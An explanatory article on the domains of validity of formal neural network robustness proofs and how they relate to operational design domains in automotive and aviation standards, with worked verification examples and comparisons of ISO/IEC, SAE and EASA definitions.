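# Domain of validity and operational design domain in formal neural network robustness claims

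## What does a formal robustness claim say, and about which inputs?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many parameters, which training sets by fitting the function to examples. Such networks read traffic signs, estimate how long an aircraft component will last and issue collision-avoidance advisories. Engineers do not write this behaviour as rules, so they cannot learn from the code how a network will respond to an untested input. In formal verification, a program tries to prove that the network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated set, including the infinitely many untested ones. If the property is that small changes to an input leave the output the same or nearly the same, the result is a robustness claim.

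Every formal robustness claim has a domain of validity, or declared domain, which is the set of inputs for which its authors assert it. Engineers who build cars and aircraft instead define an operational design domain (ODD), the range of operating conditions, such as rain intensity, road type or altitude, for which they design a system. A proof about a network covers inputs in the form of lists of numbers, so how much it contributes to safety depends on how well people have matched those inputs to the physical conditions in the ODD.

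### Networks, properties and verdicts

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, treats a network as a function f that maps a list of n real numbers to a list of m real numbers. An image classifier, for example, takes pixel intensities and outputs a score for each class. Such a function cannot be proved fully correct, because nobody can define mathematically what makes an image a picture of a cat. Verification therefore checks partial properties, each with a precondition on the input x and a postcondition on the output f(x).

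Whether a property holds depends on its precondition as well as the function. Let f(x) = x + 1, with the precondition that x is at most 0.1 and the postcondition that the output is at most 1. The property fails because x = 0.1 gives 1.1, but it would hold for the same function if the precondition were that x is at most 0.

Write D for the set of inputs that satisfy the precondition, and P for the postcondition. The claim is then

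for all x in D, P(f(x)).

A verifier is a program that takes f, D and P and searches D for an input that makes P false. If it rules out every such input, the property holds, and the result is called a proof. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once. Otherwise the verifier reports "unknown" or runs out of time. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if the claim is true whenever the verifier returns "true", and complete if the verifier returns "true" whenever the claim is true.

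*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how tools performed in an annual competition. Its main track had 3,373 problems, each made up of a precondition and postcondition, a network and a time limit. The winning tool proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182, which left about two hundred unsettled. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, and they counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. A counterexample is evidence that a property fails, but a verdict of "holds" comes with no comparable evidence, and the organisers name independently checkable proofs of such verdicts as a longer-term goal. For now, "proof" often means the verdict of a tool whose designers have argued that it is sound.

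The f in the claim is also an idealisation, because it computes with real numbers, whereas a computer rounds, and the rounding depends on the order and precision of the operations. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour switches when the order or precision changes, and all the verifiers they tested failed to bound what the deployed versions did. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the new version of the common file format for verification problems, makes the idealisation explicit by requiring an author who will accept reasoning over real numbers to declare the variables as "real".

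### The domain is an assumption

People specify the set D, and the verifier does not check whether it is the right one. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, observe that the definition of a safety property depends on the analyst's perspective and judgement. They add that the field accepts this, usually on the ground that the analyst draws on knowledge of the application. Albarghouthi agrees with those who hold that specification is harder than verification.

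In the file format that Roy and colleagues define, a problem consists of a version number, declarations of one or more networks, and a list of assertions. Some assertions constrain the input, and others describe the bad output. The solver either finds an input that satisfies them all or returns "unsatisfiable", which the competition takes to mean that the property holds. The grammar has no field for recording why an input constraint was chosen.

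Suppose an author swaps two bounds by mistake and requires an input to be at least 1 and at most 0. No number meets both conditions, so the solver correctly returns "unsatisfiable" and the property counts as proved for any network. The proof is logically valid, because "if x is in D, then P(f(x))" is true of every x when D is empty, but it gives no information about the network's behavior.

Shrinking D never makes a property harder to satisfy, because whatever holds on a set holds on each of its subsets. If D contains a single input, running the network once proves the property, provided the arithmetic is trusted. At the other extreme, the precondition excludes nothing. Albarghouthi gives the example of a small network meant to replace a large one. Requiring the two to agree on every possible image is so strong a condition that it will almost certainly fail, so a practical version requires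 agreement only near a chosen set of images.

The benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list vary widely between these extremes. One concerns a classifier of indoor objects under camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a network with 138 million parameters and lets anything from one pixel to all 150,528 input values vary. A third, on controllers for simple dynamical systems, takes the entire bounded state space as D, and its proposers point out that most other benchmarks cover only small neighbourhoods of data samples or part of the state space. A tool returns the same "holds" for each of them, so the result doesn't indicate how large a set of inputs the proof covers.

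The boundary of D is also exact. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small numerical tolerance. The 2026 organisers require counterexamples to satisfy the input constraints exactly, because loosening a precondition changes the problem. Under the old rule, one tool could prove the original property while another reported a counterexample just outside D, and both would be correct. The organisers still tolerate discrepancies of up to 0.0001 in the output constraints.

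### Four sets of inputs

Discussions of robustness often conflate four sets of inputs that have different origins. The table illustrates them using a network that classifies handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel images.

| Set | What determines it | In the digit reader |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs the network accepts | The input format | Every assignment of grey values to 784 pixels |
| Training data | Whoever collected the examples | A finite collection of scanned digits |
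| Declared domain | Whoever writes the precondition | For instance, all images within 0.1 per pixel of one particular 7 |
| Operational inputs | The sensor and the world in front of it | Whatever the scanner delivers in service |

The first set is vast, and as Albarghouthi remarks, most combinations of pixels are noise. The network returns a digit even for noise, so an output is not evidence that the input belongs to any of the other three sets.

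Training data influence the network's parameters, but the verifier's only inputs are the network and the specification. Data samples matter to a proof only if an author uses them as reference points for defining D, as most image benchmarks do with held-out test images. A proof that a property holds on D therefore does not depend on what the training data were, and a good fit to those data is no evidence that the property holds.

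The declared domain can contain inputs that will never occur. In a benchmark for sentence classifiers that Ladner and colleagues include, the proposers turn each sentence and its rewordings into points in a 30-dimensional space and take the smallest box around those points as D. The box holds a continuum of points, nearly all of which correspond to no sentence. Including these points doesn't make the claim any less true, but it may make the property harder to prove, or make it fail at a point that no user could produce.

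The inputs that matter for safety are those a network meets in operation, and nobody can list them beforehand. In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) start from the traditional verification problem, which consists of a system, the environment in which it operates, and a specification. They count finding a suitable way to formalise these among the biggest challenges in verifying AI-based systems. For robustness, they model the environment as an attacker with a set of admissible inputs, which may be smaller than the set of all inputs.

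Property P holds throughout operation if P(f(x)) holds for all x in D and every operational input lies in D. A verifier can establish the first premise, but the second concerns sensors, surroundings and users, and needs a different kind of evidence. Standards for road vehicles and aviation define these domains in their own ways, and none of their definitions exactly matches a row of the table.

### Local and global robustness

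Most published proofs concern local robustness, which means robustness around one given input. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, set out the usual definition. Take a reference input x* and a radius ε greater than 0. The network is ε-robust at x* if

for all x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, the class of f(x) is the class of f(x*).

The double bars measure distance. A common choice is the largest change in any single coordinate, which makes the "ball" of radius ε a box in which each pixel value may rise or fall by at most ε, independently of the others. In the terms used above, the ball is D and the unchanged class is P. The definition does not require the class to be correct, so if the network misclassifies x*, a proof of robustness shows that it assigns the same wrong class to every input in the ball.

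Designers seldom want a guarantee for just one ball. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the ideal as knowing the robustness of all "relevant" balls, and notes that most verifiers analyze them one at a time. Even if many balls are verified, the claim covers only their union, and inputs between them remain outside D.

Global robustness covers a whole region in one statement. Fukuda and colleagues take a box Ω, with a lower and an upper bound for each input, and two numbers ε and δ. For a chosen output of the network, which they index by ℓ, the condition is

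for all x and x′ in Ω with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, |f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(x′)| ≤ δ.

The motivating example is a network for adaptive cruise control, which should not change its command drastically between two similar traffic situations anywhere in the box Ω. The claim is "global" only over Ω, its declared domain, and the authors again choose the bounds of Ω.

A classifier that assigns more than one class within the box cannot give the same class to every pair of close inputs, because two inputs on either side of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close together. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) use definitions based on the network's confidence, a number computed from its scores. An earlier definition forbids any small input change that turns a high-confidence classification into a different one. They found this too strict even for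 networks that seemed secure, and proposed requiring agreement only where both classifications are confident.

Global robustness, the stronger claim, is harder to prove because the proof has to track two unknown inputs through the network and the difference between them, whereas a local proof tracks only one. According to Athavale and colleagues, tools for local robustness scale to networks with thousands of neurons, while the previous state of the art for the kind of global robustness they study handled at most 15 neurons. Their own method handles 500 neurons in a wide network, or six layers of 50.

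### A worked example

A network small enough to verify by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two inner neurons. Each neuron applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2)

s = 1.5 − h1 − 10 h2

The output s is a score. The declared domain D is the unit square, where x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1, and the property is s > 0. If the sign of s decides between two classes, this is also a local robustness claim, because the square is the ball of radius 0.5 around (0.5, 0.5), where the score is 1.5.

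The proof uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it and passes the ranges through the network. Albarghouthi gives the two rules this requires. For a weighted sum, the lower end of the range is the sum of the terms' smallest possible values, and the upper end is the sum of their largest. For a function that never decreases, such as ReLU, the ends of the output range are the function's values at the ends of the input range.

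1. x1 − x2 lies in [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1], so h1 lies in [0, 1].
2. x1 + x2 − 2 lies in [0 + 0 − 2, 1 + 1 − 2] = [−2, 0], so h2 lies in [0, 0]; that is, h2 = 0.
3. s lies in [1.5 − 1 − 0, 1.5 − 0 − 0] = [0.5, 1.5].

These three lines of arithmetic show that the score is at least 0.5 for all of the infinitely many inputs in D, so the property holds. The bound is exact because the input (1, 0) gives a score of 0.5.

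Interval arithmetic is often imprecise. Albarghouthi gives the example of a network that adds x to −x and so always outputs 0. For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic returns the range [−1, 1] because it treats the two terms as independent. This range is too wide to prove that the output is always at least −0.5, so a verifier that stopped there would have to return "unknown". Splitting the domain into [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] gives the range [−0.5, 0.5] on each half, which proves the property. Many complete verifiers also split a problem until crude bounds are enough to decide it, though they often split on the state of a neuron instead of the input range.

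The two-input network needed no splitting, partly because h2 is never active in D. As step 2 shows, the sum x1 + x2 − 2 is never positive on the square and reaches 0 only at the corner (1, 1). Verifiers look for such neurons because a ReLU that stays inactive throughout the precondition can be replaced by the constant 0. The network therefore computes 1.5 − h1 on D, and the proof would be the same with any other number in place of the 10.

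## How do standards define a network's domain and a system's operational design domain?

The unit square in the worked example had no physical meaning. In a real product, x1 might be a distance and x2 a speed, and someone would have to explain the limits of each range. Standards for neural network developers address this by defining a set of inputs, while standards for makers of cars and aircraft define a set of conditions in the world.

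### A set of inputs, described by the environment

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Its second part, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods and defines a domain as a set of possible inputs to a network, "characterized by attributes of the environment". An attribute is any property of an object that a person or an instrument can distinguish by measuring or naming it.

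Such a domain consists of inputs, but the developer defines it partly by facts about the surroundings. One of the committee's examples, a system that captures faces, has conditions on both the image and the surroundings. Faces must measure at least 40 by 40 pixels, which a program can check on the image. The height of the camera relative to the face, a fact about the room, also matters. Performance is best when the camera and face are level and declines once the view moves more than 30 degrees above or 20 degrees below straight on. A precondition cannot represent this decline, because an input either belongs to D or does not. Before proving anything, the developer must decide whether to exclude a face seen from 35 degrees above from the domain or include it with a weaker postcondition.

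ISO/IEC calls a domain bounded if it contains finitely many objects, which differs from the usual mathematical meaning. Mathematicians call the unit square bounded because no coordinate exceeds 1, but under the ISO/IEC definition it is an unbounded domain because it contains infinitely many points. A single object is bounded if finitely many attributes represent it, so every point of the square is a bounded object, represented by two numbers. The committee's example of a bounded domain is the set of colour images with n pixels and 8 bits per colour channel. This set has at most 256^(3n) members, which is 16,777,216 for one pixel and about 281 trillion for two. Even at thumbnail size, there are too many possible images to run a network on all of them.

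Clause 5.2 of the standard rests the concept of a domain on three pillars. In ISO documents "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and only one of the pillars is a requirement:

- A set of clearly defined attributes shall determine the domain.
- The specification of the domain should be sufficient for the system to carry out its tasks as intended.
- Training data should be representative of the data expected in use.

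As a verifier never sees the training data, the third pillar affects only how likely the network is to have the property.

ISO/IEC also recommends bounding the attributes in a robustness specification, and points out that attributes let a developer generate new members of the domain from an existing one. Its example of a local property does this by rotation. Given an image that the network correctly classifies as a car, the property is that every version rotated by up to 5 degrees is also a car. Write R(x*, θ) for the image x* turned through the angle θ. The declared domain is then

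D = { R(x*, θ) : −5 ≤ θ ≤ 5 }.

Neither the set of rotated images nor the ball of radius ε around x* contains the other, so a proof for one does not cover the other. In an image 28 pixels wide, a point 14 pixels from the centre moves by about 1.2 pixels under a 5-degree turn, so a black pixel next to a white stroke can become white. A small ball excludes that change, but it includes images with faint random noise that no rotation produces.

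ISO/IEC defines global robustness properties as guarantees over all possible inputs. A developer of an air traffic collision-avoidance network can specify one by listing the valid values of each input that the network should expect in service, because each input has a physical meaning. ISO/IEC acknowledges that defining meaningful values is harder when individual features have no meaning by themselves. In an image, for example, the only sensible range for a single pixel is everything from black to white.

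A robustness result must include a statement of its domain. For a stability criterion, which tests whether the output stays the same, the committee requires at least the space of input values, the space of output values and the expected property. The criterion applies to the whole domain, so good results on a training or validation set do not satisfy it. For a sensitivity criterion, which tests how much the output varies, the developer must give the domain and the thresholds. Any comparison of two networks on these criteria must use the same task, domain and objective. A proof for changes of 0.01 per pixel in one network and a proof for changes of 0.1 in another therefore do not show which network is more robust.

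A stability property can also be open-ended, meaning that the developer asks for the largest domain on which the network is stable. The analysis then produces the domain instead of assuming it. Someone still has to compare that domain with the inputs the product will receive, because a network can easily be stable on a large region that leaves out some important inputs.

The standard also covers reachability properties, which concern whether an agent steered by the network can get into certain states, such as a collision. For these, the developer declares a set of initial states and a model of how the environment responds to the agent's actions, rather than a set of inputs. The inputs at each later step follow from the initial states and the model. Initial states are situations in the world, so this declared set is closer to an operational design domain than a box of pixel values is.

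### Inside the domain, outside it, and differently distributed

The third part of the series deals with statistical methods. Its draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), went out for comment in December 2025 with a warning that it was not yet an international standard. The draft describes a domain as a region, chosen by meaningful criteria, within the set of all theoretically possible inputs. In-domain robustness concerns special conditions, including rare ones, that can occur within the intended domain. Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness concerns inputs or conditions that typically occur outside it.

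They illustrate the division with a speech recogniser designed for German as spoken in Germany. Distant background voices, a poor microphone and technical terms borrowed from English all fall under in-domain robustness. Austrian German, which has its own words and pronunciation, is outside the domain. A developer may still test the recogniser on it, but the drafters are clear that this doesn't mean the system is designed for it. The results show users what to expect if they use the system for Austrian German anyway.

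OOD robustness in the draft also covers changes in the proportions of data already in the domain. Suppose the intended domain has equal numbers of male and female speakers, and the recogniser gets 96 per cent of words right for men and 90 per cent for women. Its overall accuracy is 93 per cent. If four speakers in five are women, overall accuracy falls to 91.2 per cent, even though every recording is of a kind already in the domain.

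Such a shift does not affect a formal proof, because "for all x in D, P(f(x))" holds for each input separately, however often that input occurs. It can change an average over the inputs. A statistical claim therefore needs a domain that specifies both a region and a distribution over it, whereas formal verification needs only the region. The standard does not separate these two meanings consistently. It places differently distributed data under OOD robustness, but describes robustness to distribution shift in the subclause on in-domain assessment.

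The ISO/IEC draft would require an organisation to define and document the intended domain with its relevant attributes, and to state whether the property concerns behaviour inside or outside that domain. It also recommends a formal description of the type, variability and intensity of the conditions the network should withstand, "along with a justification". In this respect the draft is more demanding than the published standard's clause on stability, which requires a developer to state the domain but not to explain its limits.

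The draft also describes two ways to find those conditions. A developer can work from the top down, starting with a intended domain, such as that of an autonomous vehicle, and breaking it into weather, lighting and road conditions. Or the developer can work from the bottom up, collecting failures from field data until they reveal an unforeseen kind of disturbance. The draft prescribes the top-down method at the start of a project, when there is little field data. A domain written then reflects the conditions the developer thought of, so the draft allows changes to it during development.

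### The operational design domain of a road vehicle

Car makers generally take their definition of an operational design domain (ODD) from SAE J3016, which sets out the levels of driving automation and is published by SAE International, an engineers' association. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions for which a driving automation system, or a feature of it, is specifically designed. These conditions include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. One car can have several ODDs, for instance one for a motorway function and another for automated parking. A feature at Level 5, the highest level of automation, has no such limits by definition.

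An operational design domain (ODD) is a set of conditions. It might include "moderate rain on a two-lane road at dusk", under which a camera could record countless different images. The limits of an ODD may also have nothing to do with a network. A company may exclude a neighbouring city because it has no permit or detailed map there, even though the car's vision network would work equally well in that city.

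Much of the later material uses variants of the J3016 wording. ISO 34501 (2022), a vocabulary for test scenarios, and the European Union's implementing regulation on automated driving systems, (EU) 2022/1426, use it almost unchanged. ISO/TR 4804 (2020), a technical report on the safety of such systems, also used it; ISO/TS 5083 replaced that report in 2025. ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without any fault in the system, has a shorter version.

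A definition of this kind describes what an ODD is but does not list what a manufacturer should specify. ISO 34503 (2023) provides a taxonomy with the same three main branches as its British predecessor, BSI's PAS 1883 (2020).

| Branch | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Scenery | The fixed surroundings: zones, the drivable area and its surface, junctions, bridges, tunnels and roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, particles such as fog or dust, illumination, connectivity |
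| Dynamic elements | Other road users, and the vehicle's own motion, such as its speed |

A 2018 report for the US Department of Transportation had divided much the same material into six categories: physical infrastructure, operational constraints, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions and zones. Connectivity is a separate category there but part of the environment in ISO 34503. A careful author can express most ODDs in either scheme. Neither scheme describes the camera's output, so two cars with different cameras can have the same ODD and receive different pixel values on the same stretch of road.

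Regulators use the ODD to divide responsibility between the manufacturer, which declares the domain, and the authority, which can hold the manufacturer to it. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping systems, sets outer limits, and the manufacturer defines the conditions within them under which its system operates without driver intervention. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h and to roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. A later amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h. Under a framework document from WP.29, the UN forum that writes such regulations, manufacturers should document at least the road types, geographic area, speed range, weather, time of day, and any other constraints.

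An ODD describes the conditions designers built a system for, which may differ from the conditions in which people expect it to operate. ISO 34503 therefore has a separate term for the latter, the target operational domain. Suppose a town wants to run a shuttle bus all year on a route where it snows in January, but the bus's ODD excludes snowfall. Snowfall is then in the target domain but outside the ODD. The town can suspend the service on snowy days, or the manufacturer can extend the ODD and produce evidence for the extension. Redefining the target domain to exclude snow would not help, because the bus would still encounter snow on the route.

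Some definitions blur this distinction. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, defines the ODD as the "set of environments and situations the item is to operate within". This is closer to a target domain than to what the designers had in mind. If an engineer proves a property for an ODD in the J3016 sense, a reader who uses the UL 4600 definition may think the proof covers everywhere the product goes.

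### Two domains in aviation

Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), including engineers from Thales and Airbus, offer what they call a first rigorous characterisation of ODDs for aeronautical products that use machine learning. They contrast their data-centred approach with that of the road sector, where developers build an ODD from scenarios. They propose dimensions for explicitly capturing each parameter that defines the ODD. A parameter with a range is much closer to a precondition than a scenario is.

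The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a similar approach in its Concept Paper on machine learning, whose second issue was published in March 2024. The paper gives companies seeking approval ("applicants") an early view of what the agency may expect, but it is not yet definitive guidance. It defines two domains at two levels.

The operational domain (OD) is the set of operating conditions under which the whole AI-based system should work as intended, in line with a document describing how people will operate it. Aircraft makers have long had to identify such conditions, and the certification rules for large aeroplanes already refer to "operating and environmental conditions". EASA considers the existing practice too informal for AI-based systems.

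Engineers can trace conventional source code back to requirements. In 2025 slides, SAE International, an engineers' association, and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, note that the low-level design of a trained model has no such direct link to functional needs. The description of the operating conditions then has to serve some of the purposes that detailed requirements serve for conventional software, because it guides the choice of training data.

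EASA defines the ODD for the AI/ML constituent, the part of the system built around the trained model. It adapted the definition from SAE J3016, where the term applies to a driving automation system. ODD therefore applies to a whole system or feature in a car but to a component in an aircraft, and a car maker's ODD corresponds more closely to an aircraft maker's OD. EASA's glossary also uses "domain" on its own to mean a sector of aviation, such as air traffic management or crew training.

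Having two levels lets an applicant record details that do not belong in a description of the whole aircraft. For a camera, these may include brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Blur directly affects the pixel values, even though a pilot would not think of it as an operating condition. The applicant should trace each ODD parameter to the corresponding OD parameter where there is one.

An ODD range can differ from the corresponding OD range. It can be narrower, which limits the design to the part of the OD where the model performs as required. The system will then meet some conditions that the model wasn't designed for, and another component or the pilot has to handle them. In exceptional cases, an ODD range can be wider, to improve the model's performance. For example, if a landing aid has to work between 1 and 5 kilometres from a runway, its designers might develop the network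 for distances from 0.5 to 6 kilometres, so that 5 kilometres is not at the edge of its training range.

Letting applicants narrow the range carries a risk. EASA describes defining the ODD as an iterative process and suggests that applicants could stop once the model meets certain performance requirements. An applicant whose network fails in haze could take haze out of the ODD, and a proof that failed before may then succeed with no change to the network. Tracing parameters to the OD gives some protection because the OD still lists haze, but a reader who sees only the proof and the ODD would miss the difference.

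The definition also includes dependencies between parameters. For example, air temperature falls with altitude, by about 6.5 degrees Celsius per kilometre in the standard model of the lower atmosphere. Suppose an applicant allows altitudes h from 0 to 10 kilometres and temperatures within 20 degrees of the standard value 15 − 6.5h. The temperature range is then −5 to 35 degrees at sea level and −70 to −30 degrees at 10 kilometres. If the definition leaves out this dependency, the smallest box containing all these combinations pairs every altitude with every temperature from −70 to 35 degrees. The allowed combinations fill only 38 per cent of that box. A verifier that searches the whole box might therefore find a counterexample in conditions that do not occur, such as 35 degrees at 10 kilometres.

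EASA's ODD specifies distributions as well as ranges. The distributions matter for data collection, because EASA considers a data set representative if its key characteristics are distributed much as they are in the intended application. A proof doesn't use the distributions, so someone who turns this kind of ODD into a precondition keeps only the ranges and dependencies.

The format for documenting these domains is less settled. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (Werner, 2025) found that EASA specifies properties of the OD and ODD but no format or method for defining them, and proposed tables based on ISO 34503, the road taxonomy. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner and Christensen, 2026) also proposes a tabular language for both domains. In practice, as Stefani (2026)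 remarks, an ODD is often just a list, although applicants have to demonstrate that theirs is complete.

### Classes of data inside and outside the ODD

EASA also names classes of data according to how they relate to the ODD. The examples in the table use a hypothetical case in which a landing aid has only two ODD parameters, the distance to the runway (1 to 5 kilometres) and the height of the sun above the horizon (5 to 60 degrees), and values near the ends of either range are rare.

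| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD and not a special case | 3 km, sun at 35° |
| Edge case | One parameter has a value that seldom occurs | 3 km, sun at 6° |
| Corner case | At least two parameters have rare values at once | 1.1 km, sun at 6° |
| Outlier | At least one parameter is out of range | 3 km, sun at 2° |
| Inlier | An error in handling the data puts a value wrongly inside the ODD | A distance of 4 nautical miles (7.4 km), recorded as 4 km |
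| Novelty | All existing parameters are in range, but a missing parameter would have put the data outside | 3 km, sun at 35°, snow covering the runway markings |

A corner case that is not part of the intended function is called "infeasible" and lies outside the ODD. Despite their names, edge and corner cases depend on how often values occur, not where they lie in the range. For example, if a landing aid seldom operated at midday, a sun height in the middle of the range could be an edge case.

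A formal proof over the two ranges covers nominal data, edge cases and corner cases equally. This is an advantage over testing, because a test set drawn from ordinary flights would contain few corner cases. The proof does not cover outliers. An inlier can spoil training or testing, but it does not invalidate a proof whose bounds an engineer set independently of the data.

Novelties are the hardest class to handle for anyone relying on a proof. An engineer who checks the snowy approach against the ODD finds both parameters in range and may conclude that the proof applies. But if the proof was developed from images of clear runways, D may not contain the snowy image. EASA attributes novelties to an incomplete characterisation of the ODD and allows applicants to add them to it after analysis. The engineer must first recognise the missing parameter, however, and checking the existing parameters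 will not reveal it.

EASA defines out-of-distribution (OOD) data as data sampled from a distribution other than that of the training set, such as data collected at another time or in another environment. If all the training images date from summer and the ODD includes winter, a winter image is out of distribution but inside the ODD. Conversely, a developer who trains on sun heights from 0 to 60 degrees may have many examples at 2 degrees, which is in distribution but outside the ODD. ISO/IEC 24029-3 instead defines OOD robustness mainly by reference to the intended domain. In its recogniser example, Austrian German stays outside the intended domain even if the training set includes some Austrian recordings. Under EASA's definition, those recordings would be part of the reference distribution. A report that a network "handles OOD inputs" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether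 the reference is the training distribution or the intended domain.

### Rules still in preparation

European aviation has no final rules on these definitions yet. On 10 November 2025, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 to consult on future rules. EASA says it proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, lists the operational domain among the notice's main subjects. The notice sets out a generic framework, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to incorporate it into the regulations for each branch of aviation.

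That second notice is missing from the list of recent work that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference of civil aviation authorities. The paper describes assurance as evidence that a system functions safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain", and suggests that authorities ask applicants where that domain ends and what the system should not be used for. The list does include a proposed third issue of the Concept Paper, which was published on 3 June and open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposed issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, to symbolic AI, and to systems that operate with a remote human or none at all.

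Industry is preparing its own standard on machine learning in aircraft, to be published as ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. As of August 2025, the standard had not appeared, and the two organizations planned to publish a companion report of use cases in the second quarter of 2026. EASA expects to refine its guidance as work on the standard progresses and wants the parameters of an ODD to come from industry standards.

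### From conditions to inputs

Let O be an ODD, a set of conditions c, and let X(c) be the set of all inputs that the sensors could deliver to the network under condition c. A proof that P holds on D covers the whole ODD if

for all c in O, X(c) is contained in D.

For a collision-avoidance network that receives distances and speeds, this is fairly easy to check, because the inputs measure the conditions directly and X(c) contains little more than the true values and the sensor error. For a camera, X(c) is a vast set of images with no simple description. Different conditions can also produce the same image. Thick fog and a dirty lens might both produce the same grey image, so if the ODD includes fog but excludes dirty lenses, it is impossible to tell from the image alone whether the system is inside its ODD.

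The standards define O and D in some detail, but none of these definitions gives X. The table compares them. Aviation has two rows because the agency separates the system from its machine-learning part.

| Notion | What the set contains | Who declares it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain, in ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Network inputs, picked out by attributes of the environment | The developer who specifies the robustness property | The network |
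| ODD of a road vehicle, in SAE J3016 and ISO 34503 | Conditions in the world: scenery, environment, dynamic elements | The manufacturer, within any limits that regulators set | A driving automation system or one of its features |
| OD, in EASA's guidance | Conditions in the world, in line with the planned operation | The applicant | The whole AI-based system |
| ODD, in EASA's guidance | Values of operating parameters, some of them properties of the sensor data, with ranges, distributions and dependencies | The applicant | The machine-learning constituent |

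## How are the conditions of an operational design domain written as constraints on numbers?

Verifiers accept constraints on numbers, but manufacturers often describe an ODD in words. *Operational Design Domains in Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) lists the conditions for Drive Pilot, a Mercedes-Benz system for motorway traffic jams. The system worked only in heavy traffic on an autobahn with at least two lanes, visible lane markings and no tunnels, at up to 60 km/h. In heavy rain, it alerted the driver to take over. The speed limit is already a constraint on a number. The absence of tunnels is a yes-or-no condition, and "heavy rain" needs a threshold before a program can test for it.

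A developer turns such a list into a precondition by choosing attributes, giving each a type and a unit, and recording how they depend on one another. The developer then identifies which attributes the network's inputs measure and describes the resulting set in a form that a verifier accepts.

### Attributes, types and units

The attributes usually come from a taxonomy such as ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), which also sets requirements for the format of an ODD definition. That format suits regulators and other people who do not write code. ASAM is an association of car makers, suppliers and tool vendors that standardises data formats for vehicle development. It wanted a format that programs could also process, and drafted a concept paper for one called OpenODD.

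The concept paper separates ideas such as rain, which are either part of an ODD or not, from the quantities that describe them, such as rainfall rate in millimetres per hour or droplet size in millimetres. Both are attributes in the sense used here, but rain has a yes/no type and rainfall rate has a numerical type. Each quantity needs a data type, and ASAM also requires a unit unless the quantity is a unitless ratio.

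A verifier works on numbers without units, so someone has to convert every limit to the unit of the corresponding network input. If a network receives speed in metres per second and a developer enters a limit of 130 km/h as 130, the declared domain extends to 468 km/h.

The table gives typed attributes for a hypothetical motorway system.

| Attribute | Type | Unit | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|---|
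| Rain intensity | Number | mm/h | 0 to 50 |
| Speed | Number | km/h | 0 to 130, but at most 60 when rain exceeds 10 mm/h |
| Lanes in each direction | Whole number | None | 2 or more |
| Road type | Category | None | Motorway |
| Tunnel | Yes/no | None | No |

Categories such as road type are coded as numbers when the network receives them as inputs. A developer might code a motorway as 1 and any other road as 0. A verifier that searches the range from 0 to 1 will also include 0.5, which corresponds to no road. Running a separate check for each permitted category, with the code fixed at that category's value, avoids this.

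### A dependency between rain and speed

In the table, the permitted speed depends on the rain. Write r for rain intensity and v for speed. The permitted set is

An operational design domain can be written as the set of values its variables may take. For two variables r and v, one such set is S = {0 ≤ r ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 130} ∪ {10 < r ≤ 50 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 60}. This set allows v to be from 0 to 130 when r is from 0 to 10, but only from 0 to 60 when r is above 10 and at most 50.

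On a graph of speed against rain, S is an L-shaped region made of two rectangles. Their areas are 10 × 130 = 1,300 and 40 × 60 = 2,400, for a total of 3,700. The smallest box around S pairs every rain intensity up to 50 with every speed up to 130, so its area is 50 × 130 = 6,500. The remaining 2,800, or 43 per cent of the box, lies outside the ODD and consists entirely of fast driving in heavier rain.

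Some ODD formats cannot express conditional rules. The OpenODD concept paper proposes conditional statements for these rules, and one of its examples limits speed to 60 km/h in heavy rain. ASAM wrote that example in two candidate notations, but one version allows exactly 60 km/h and the other requires a speed below 60 km/h.

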